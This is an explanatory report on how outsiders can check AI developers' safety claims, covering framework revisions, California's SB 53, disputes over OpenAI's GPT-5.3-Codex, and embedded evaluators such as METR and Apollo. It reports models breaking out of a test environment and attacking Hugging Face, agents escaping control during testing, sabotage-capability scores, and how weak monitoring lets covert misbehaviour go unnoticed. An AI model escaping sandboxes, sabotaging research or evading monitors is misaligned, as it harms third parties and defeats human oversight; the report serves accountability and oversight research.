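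Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. On whether changes were announced, partly announced or silent, their agreement with Zhu was 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. They disagreed mostly about where "partly announced" begins. On whether a change was silent, they matched Zhu in 94% of cases. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

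The rates are therefore probably roughly right, but no second person checked them. Zhu wrote the codebook, had a hypothesis about the answer and made the final decisions. Every model used also came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Anthropic's revisions came out close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but a model from another company would have been a better check.

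The rates also depend on the unit counted. When Zhu counted sections of the framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has measured how well companies in other industries announce changes to their safety policies, so there is nothing to compare these rates with.

At any of these rates, the framework on a company's website today may differ from the one that applied when the company tested the model, and the changelog is not a reliable record of the differences. Anyone reading a system card therefore needs the older text itself. Zhu has released the collected versions with digital fingerprints, which makes comparing them much easier.

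### What California requires

Under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, keeping the promises in a framework is a legal duty. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies most heavily to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out their main duties:

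- They must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year.
- If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- With each new or substantially modified model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

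In addition to these duties, the law bans materially false safety statements, with an exception for those made in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it.

The act largely lets developers decide what their frameworks promise. A framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds, for example, but the state does not set any. A company must also explain why it revised its framework, but it does not have to list what it revised. Because it has 30 days to publish a revision, the version on its website may be out of date for up to a month. Zhu found no sign that the duty to explain revisions has made changelogs more informative. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed after, but these are too few to show what effect the law had.

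The act defines "catastrophic" narrowly. The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model.

Most of what developers state under the act goes to readers who have no duty to check it.

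| What the developer provides | Who receives it | Who must check it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and justification for changes | The public | Nobody |
| Summary of risk assessments for a new model | The public | Nobody |
| Summary of risks from using models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Nobody |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | The Office must review them |

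The act requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but not to use any. The incident reports also cover little, because a hack that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would usually not count as a critical safety incident.

The act makes an investigation easier once somebody suspects a false statement. A company that redacts a document must keep the full text for five years. A company also may not retaliate against staff responsible for critical safety risks who reasonably believe it has violated the act and report this to the Attorney General. It must give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. They may be the most likely to notice a false statement, because they can see evidence that outsiders can't.

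### What the EU code adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes a little further on revisions. According to Zhu, developers that sign the code must assess their framework at least every twelve months, and each update needs a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. They must also send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

The AI Office therefore has the documents it needs to compare every version with the one before, as Zhu did, but none of these duties requires anyone to make the comparison. A changelog can also state "how" only in general terms, as with the one-third of changes that Zhu found were only partly announced.

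Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. This improvement seems easy to make, since developers already know what they edited. Readers would also need the earlier versions to check the list. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework lists changes across four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so nobody outside the company can check the list.

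### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of California's law came about a month after it took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI had promised in that framework not to release a model rated high until it had put safeguards in place.

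OpenAI did have safeguards against people using the model for hacking. According to its system card, the company had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored risky use, and sent some risky traffic to a less capable model. The card's account of these safeguards summarizes an internal report, so outsiders can't see all the evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that they were sufficient.

The dispute was about a different set of safeguards, meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with a high cybersecurity rating.

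OpenAI replied that this reading was wrong, although it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI had put this interpretation in the system card published with the model. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy and so didn't require the safeguards.

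If the safeguards were missing, The Midas Project is right that OpenAI broke its promise unless OpenAI was correct about both the meaning of the ambiguous clause and the model's autonomy. OpenAI wrote the clause, ran the tests and made the judgement on autonomy, so outsiders have little independent evidence on either point.

The system card contains evidence for both sides on autonomy. In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, and its predecessor in 8. OpenAI wrote that the new model's behaviour suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

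However, a model can improve at a task without becoming highly capable at it. Irregular, an outside security company, tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI also ruled out a high rating for the model's ability to improve AI systems.

Another outside group, Apollo Research, tested the ability that the missing safeguards were partly meant to contain. It found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to do so, scoring 0.88 out of 1 against 0.75 for GPT-5.2. The model rarely acted deceptively without being told to. Apollo noted that the higher scores may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model being incapable of sabotage. But the tasks were short, so the results provide little evidence about long-range autonomy.

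This evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so there is no agreed score to judge the model against.

### When OpenAI explained what it had meant

OpenAI deserves some credit for stating its interpretation openly when it released the model. But it already had the test results by then, and a prior commitment is supposed to stop a developer from choosing the most convenient reading after seeing the results. A trial team would face the same objection if it waited until its paper to explain what it had meant by its registered outcome, even if the explanation was sincere.

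Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous and that OpenAI should have either admitted that it failed to follow its plan or changed the plan before the release. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule first. This seems right whichever reading is correct, because publishing a one-sentence clarification before testing would have taken very little effort and given readers a rule to hold OpenAI to.

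Zhu's method would miss this kind of change because Zhu compared versions of frameworks and excluded system cards. A company's silent revision rate does not rise when the company reinterprets a commitment without editing the text.

The interpretation matters legally because SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not failures to comply with a framework. The exception could protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, if that claim was reasonable. But if a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could apparently be liable for releasing the model even if it had sincerely misunderstood its own rule.

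No court has ruled on the dispute. In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office doesn't appear to have taken any public action on the complaint since.

### Why vague commitments are hard to break

A commitment can be worded so loosely that no result clearly violates it, and the GPT-5.3-Codex clause is one example. Here are three invented versions of one promise.

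| Wording | What an outsider would have to show |
|---|---|
| "If a model solves more than half of test set T, we will have an outside firm test it before release" | A score above 50% and a release without the outside test |
| "If a model is highly capable at hacking, we will have it tested before release" | That the model is "highly capable", and that whatever the developer did wasn't a test |
| "If our experts judge it necessary, we may arrange further testing" | Nothing could show a breach |

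Google DeepMind also made its wording less specific. Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to refer to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. In version 3.0 it kept "substantially accelerating" but dropped the example and replaced the years with "historical rates". The company told readers that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. If progress now ran at two and a half times the 2020–2024 rate, a reader of the old version could argue strongly that DeepMind had crossed its threshold. Under the new version, DeepMind could reply that it didn't consider this substantial, or that it was comparing with a different period.

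Vague wording also makes a later claim of compliance less informative. Suppose half of all developers carry out the safeguard that readers expected, and all of these say they followed their framework. If the promise was precise, perhaps 10% of the others would make the same claim, and a reader could be 91% confident that a developer making it had the safeguard in place. If the promise was so vague that 80% of the others could make the claim without lying outright, the reader could be only 56% confident. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 1.25.

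Developers can't always be precise. A fixed score may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company that publishes one may face pressure to keep a bad test. It could still name a provisional test and score, state how it will interpret the result, and publish any change before it tests the next model. OpenAI relied on indirect tests of autonomy for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it could have put those tests and a pass mark in its framework.

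SB 53 gives developers some reason to do the opposite. A company that sets a precise threshold can be penalised for crossing it, whereas one that promises to take "appropriate" measures is much harder to catch. The law punishes broken promises but does little to discourage empty ones. (Whether the penalties are large enough to deter anybody is a separate question.)

### Safety statements as possible consumer deception

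Officials can also challenge a safety claim under consumer protection laws, which have long prohibited businesses from misleading the public. US states began using these laws against OpenAI in 2026.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1. The lawsuit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, particularly children, and four of its ten counts allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. When the Florida Attorney General's Office announced the lawsuit, it accused the company and Altman of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside OpenAI.

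In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. In a letter of August 4, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), several states objected that OpenAI had never confirmed that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was secure or isolated. The same month, OpenAI called for SB 53 to cover this kind of failure. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security.

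California subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued it on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on violations of other laws.

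No court has ruled on these allegations. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reported OpenAI's response that it had improved safety since the summer. That response doesn't address whether the company's earlier statements were true.

Federal regulators may act too. In early October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. It isn't clear whether the FTC is treating their safety statements as deceptive.

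The California case shows that legal powers can help investigators discover safety problems, but that the discovery can come late. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, which an outsider could not have learned by comparing a system card with a framework. But the state opened its investigation only after the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI says it didn't know about until Hugging Face told it. The state also complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

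## Outside review of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety claims

Unlike state investigators, outside experts can see a company's internal evidence before anything goes wrong, if the company gives them access. METR, the nonprofit that was to examine Anthropic's hacking incidents, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with such access. In a review published in October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but found that Anthropic's evidence fell far short of showing that its models were safe to trust.

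### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the models the company had on July 15. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. One part covers misalignment, here meaning the risk that a model with broad access to an organisation's systems could secretly tamper with them, for example by falsifying the results of safety research or poisoning the data used to train its successor.

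Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary. The commentary also reports that Anthropic had lowered its confidence about chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters.

Several of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument about misalignment depend on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine oversight without anyone noticing. If the models lack these abilities, Anthropic would probably have seen signs of any severe misalignment, so the absence of such signs is reassuring.

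Anthropic also argued that its monitoring would probably limit the damage from many kinds of misbehaviour inside the company. It reasoned that a harmful model would probably make several attempts, some on monitored systems, and that staff would probably notice at least one and respond.

How reassuring a clean record is depends on how good the monitoring is. As an invented example, suppose a model makes ten attempts, 80% of its activity is monitored, and the monitor catches half of the attempts it sees. If the attempts are independent, there is only a 0.6% chance that all ten go unnoticed (0.6¹⁰), so a clean record is about 165 times as likely from a model that made no attempts as from one that made ten. But if only 30% of activity is monitored and the monitor catches a fifth of the attempts it sees, all ten go unnoticed 54% of the time, and a clean record is less than twice as likely from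 the model that made no attempts. Assuming independence also makes a clean record look more reassuring than it should, because a model that can evade a monitor once can probably do it again.

Anthropic acknowledged some of these weaknesses. It included among the limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

### What METR could read

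In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the evidence Anthropic described supported its conclusions, but not whether Anthropic had described that evidence correctly. Their review is therefore closer to the expert check at *BMJ Open* than to an audit.

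Even with this limited access, METR saw examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed description of gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them, but omitting them made the public version more reassuring than the internal one.

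The public version did contain some bad news on the same subject. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz lists a section about unmonitored, unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they made small changes in response to its comments during its publication check but changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. Still, a right of veto makes a favourable review weaker evidence, because readers can't tell how many unfavourable ones a company has blocked.

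### Why a correct conclusion wasn't enough

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that this kind of assessment would detect a higher risk.

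The reason matters because capabilities change. In the invented example below, the risk is the chance that a model tries to cause serious harm, times the chance it is capable of succeeding, times the chance monitoring fails to stop it.

| Invented example | Weak model, poor safeguards | Strong model, poor safeguards | Strong model, good safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tries to cause serious harm | 20% | 20% | 2% |
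| Model is capable of succeeding | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Monitoring fails to stop it | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Overall risk | 0.1% | 5% | 0.05% |

A developer with a weak model and poor safeguards can truthfully report a low risk. If the developer then trains a much stronger model and changes nothing else, the risk rises fiftyfold. A reader who had attributed the earlier low risk to the safeguards would not expect the increase.

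Knowing that METR agreed with Anthropic is not enough, because the agreement applied to the models Anthropic had in July. By the time the review appeared three months later, Anthropic had released another model, Opus 5. The conclusion would have been much easier to extend to new models if the safeguards had been the main reason for the low risk. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly as models get larger.

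### Earlier reviews and Anthropic's responses

METR (2026) had come to a similar view in May, when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's previous risk report. In that part, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Some of its evidence came from an internal survey about how people used the model.

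METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". This kind of error can matter in a small sample, and someone reading only the summary would have had little chance of spotting it.

If METR had relied on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field since its release.

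Anthropic responded by preparing changes to its report, and METR also reviewed the expected new version. METR still concluded in the updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both reviews and recommended the original, which covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing the original protects readers much as the edit history of a trial registration does. Without it, a company could fix the problems its reviewer found and then publish a clean assessment, and nobody would know how reliable its unreviewed work was.

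METR also published two versions of its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. One covers the report as of February 11, and the other covers a revision METR received on March 3. METR (2026) said it would publish another update if changes in the final public version materially affected its opinions.

Outside reviewers had less access in October 2026 than METR had in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025 and put the risk at very low but not fully negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. The October 2026 reviewers had only the internal report, although they were judging much more capable models.

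OpenAI's earlier outside reviews relied partly on its own attestations. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. This is a sensible use of a checklist because an expert asked for the answers and read them, although they were still OpenAI's statements about itself.

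METR then tried assessing several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Because METR assessed whole companies rather than single models, it could cover systems that no customer had used.

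### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how Anthropic trained them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the company may have used the model internally for a long time, and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught problems such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

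Having to hand over evidence for outside review also led Anthropic to correct its own account of its incidents, before METR had examined anything. Anthropic had found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

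Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given a six-member team from METR employee-like access, starting in October. Anthropic compared the team to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

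Anthropic uses outside evaluators instead of publishing everything because some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to see that evidence on the public's behalf.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but the public may still miss a lot, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

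That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company accelerates AI research would interest its rivals. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement if METR is more likely than Anthropic to report a bad result, as its record of critical reviews suggests.

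METR used the same access to review Anthropic's August claims about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without this review, readers would have had only Anthropic's own judgement.

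### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman matched Amodei's promise in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

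| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Main limits on what the public will learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Safety practices, incidents, and the alignment of models and training | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Apollo needs confirmation for anything it learns from employees |
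| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | The work covers one training run at first |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR had tested OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in the year. Under the new agreement, it can choose what to look for within the training run, using saved versions of the model and records of how it behaved. Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks more like contract work for OpenAI.

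Apollo's plan is unusually specific. Six people will spend four months testing four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting oversight, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The team can publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

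The rule about employees brings self-attestation back into the assessment. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a month, Apollo can't publish this unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An honest company loses little under this rule, and a refusal would look suspicious. But readers might not learn what OpenAI had declined to confirm.

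Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many old transcripts. OpenAI must approve the staff and any further access, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

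Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because outsiders can't test those models themselves. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. If the committee acts on the report, the private findings could still change OpenAI's behaviour, though the public would have no direct way to know.

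Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, which is covering only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic similarly says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

Several safety researchers think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement could easily deter an employee from reporting a false statement.

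OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It says the programme meets its commitments under the White House accord on AI. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

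### Evaluators who work by invitation

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to comparing METR with bank examiners, because examiners have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

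The point about authority is correct, and it applies even more strongly to OpenAI, whose pilots with Apollo and Transluce end after a few months or weeks unless OpenAI agrees to more. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. An assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle in the first report, even if nobody asks them to be.

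Independence is harder to judge. Social ties could make reviewers lenient without their realising it, and rules about shares and payments don't prevent that. But METR's reviews of Anthropic have been quite harsh, and its funding doesn't appear to depend on any one AI company's goodwill. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A company that ended the arrangement after a critical report would also attract attention, provided the evaluator was free to say what had happened.

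### An immature science and a small workforce

Better access doesn't help much if nobody knows how to interpret the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that somebody could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A company may report good results on alignment tests only because its training taught the model to do well on those tests.

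METR's experience at Anthropic supports this. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain which was right. A financial auditor who finds an empty bank account does not face this uncertainty. The best available reply is that evaluators can still check narrower statements, such as whether a monitor covered a particular training run or whether a survey answer was counted correctly. Apollo's four claims are closer to this kind of statement, although "reasoning would be detectable" is still much harder to test than a bank balance.

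Cotra proposes making more of the evidence public so that the wider field can argue about it and develop standards. That conflicts with the redaction rights both companies have kept. If only a few embedded evaluators see the best evidence, other researchers can't learn from it or notice the evaluators' mistakes.

There are also few evaluators. Gyges considers METR too small to check Anthropic, and METR has now agreed to assess OpenAI as well. In Anthropic's wider search for incidents, an automated first scan reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million that needed a closer look, and Anthropic had Claude review those. Six people working full-time would need nearly 13 years to do the same review at one minute per transcript.

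Evaluators will have to rely on AI models for much of this reading too. If they use the company's own model, they depend on the system whose trustworthiness they are assessing. Transluce's agreement helps a little because it lets the team use some of its own tools.

More staff and deeper access would also give hackers more ways in. In 2026, attackers stole a key METR used for public models and, in a later incident, probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator with employee-like access to several AI companies would be a very attractive target, so those companies have a legitimate reason to limit what leaves their machines.

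## Designing an audit: who picks the auditor, who pays and what is checked

AI developers choose their own outside evaluators and negotiate the terms with them. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose their own pollution auditors, many of whom filed false reports. In an experiment there, the same auditors reported much more truthfully when somebody else chose, paid and checked them.

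### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

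Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of these for new rules, which applied to the 2009 and 2010 audits:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average, well below the 40,000 or so that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost.
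- Engineers from independent colleges returned to measure a random fifth of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

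Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The improvement persisted when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the new rules with its reports under the old ones, so better auditors can't explain it.

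The experiment introduced the new rules together, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Higher pay won't stop an auditor from taking a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements, and repeat measurements are a weak deterrent if plants can still hire auditors known to be lenient. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. They have some non-randomized evidence that the bonuses alone improved accuracy.

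The experiment also does not show who would pay in the long run, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. Roughly three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit, so better rules for auditors did not stop plants from avoiding audits.

### How large a penalty has to be

Catching a false statement doesn't deter anybody unless something follows. Suppose a developer cares only about money and would gain G from a false statement. A fine of F deters it only if

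audit probability × detection probability × F ≥ G

| Chance of an audit | Chance that the audit detects the falsehood | Fine | Expected cost of the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | $1 million | $50,000 |
| 100% | 50% | $1 million | $500,000 |
| 100% | 90% | $1 million | $900,000 |
| 10% | 50% | $20 million | $1 million |

The maximum penalty under California's frontier AI law is $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company subject to the law's strictest duties takes in that much in less than a day. At the odds in the first row, the expected fine is less than an hour's revenue. If a false statement lets the company release a major model a week earlier, a fine of this size probably won't deter it, even if an audit is certain to happen and is accurate.

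This calculation leaves out reputation, which may matter more than the fine. A developer caught lying could lose customers and staff, and investors might sue. But a developer who is caught won't necessarily be fined, because a prosecutor has to bring a case and win it. The formula also applies only to statements the developer knows are false, not to sincere errors such as Anthropic's misconfigured test machines. Still, the threat of a penalty might make a company check more carefully before it publishes.

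The penalty could also be a delay instead of a fine. Authors at *BMJ Open* had a reason to act on the expert's requests because the editor hadn't yet accepted their papers. Similarly, if a developer couldn't release a model until its auditor had confirmed the main safety claims, each week of delay could cost it far more than $1 million.

### How many claims to check

An auditor rarely has time to check everything. If six of the 56 safety claims that Moshood and colleagues found in two system cards were false, an auditor who checked ten at random would have about a 71% chance of picking at least one false claim. The chance that all ten would be true is 50/56 × 49/55 × ... × 41/47, or about 29%.

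| False claims among the 56 | Chance of picking at least one in 10 checks | In 21 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 38% |
| 3 | 45% | 76% |
| 6 | 71% | 95% |

A small sample is therefore fairly good at catching a developer that is careless throughout, but poor at catching a single false statement about something important. If ten random checks find nothing wrong, readers should trust the document only moderately more, because that result is about 3.5 times as likely when no claims are false as when six are.

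The table's figures hold only if the auditor recognises every false claim it checks. If the auditor recognises them only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the six false claims falls from 71% to 44%. An auditor without access to internal evidence will often recognise them less than half the time.

The arithmetic also gives every claim equal weight, although some matter more than others. A sensible auditor would check every claim that the decision to release the model depends on, and a random sample of the rest. The developer must not choose the sample or learn it in advance. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could pollute less that day, which is one reason the repeat visits had to be unannounced.

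Suppose a developer is considering adding one false statement to a card with 55 true ones. It is sure it will be audited, and the auditor will check ten of the 56 statements at random. If each check detects a falsehood half the time, the chance of getting caught is about 9%, so a $1 million fine has an expected cost of only about $89,000.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of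 the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

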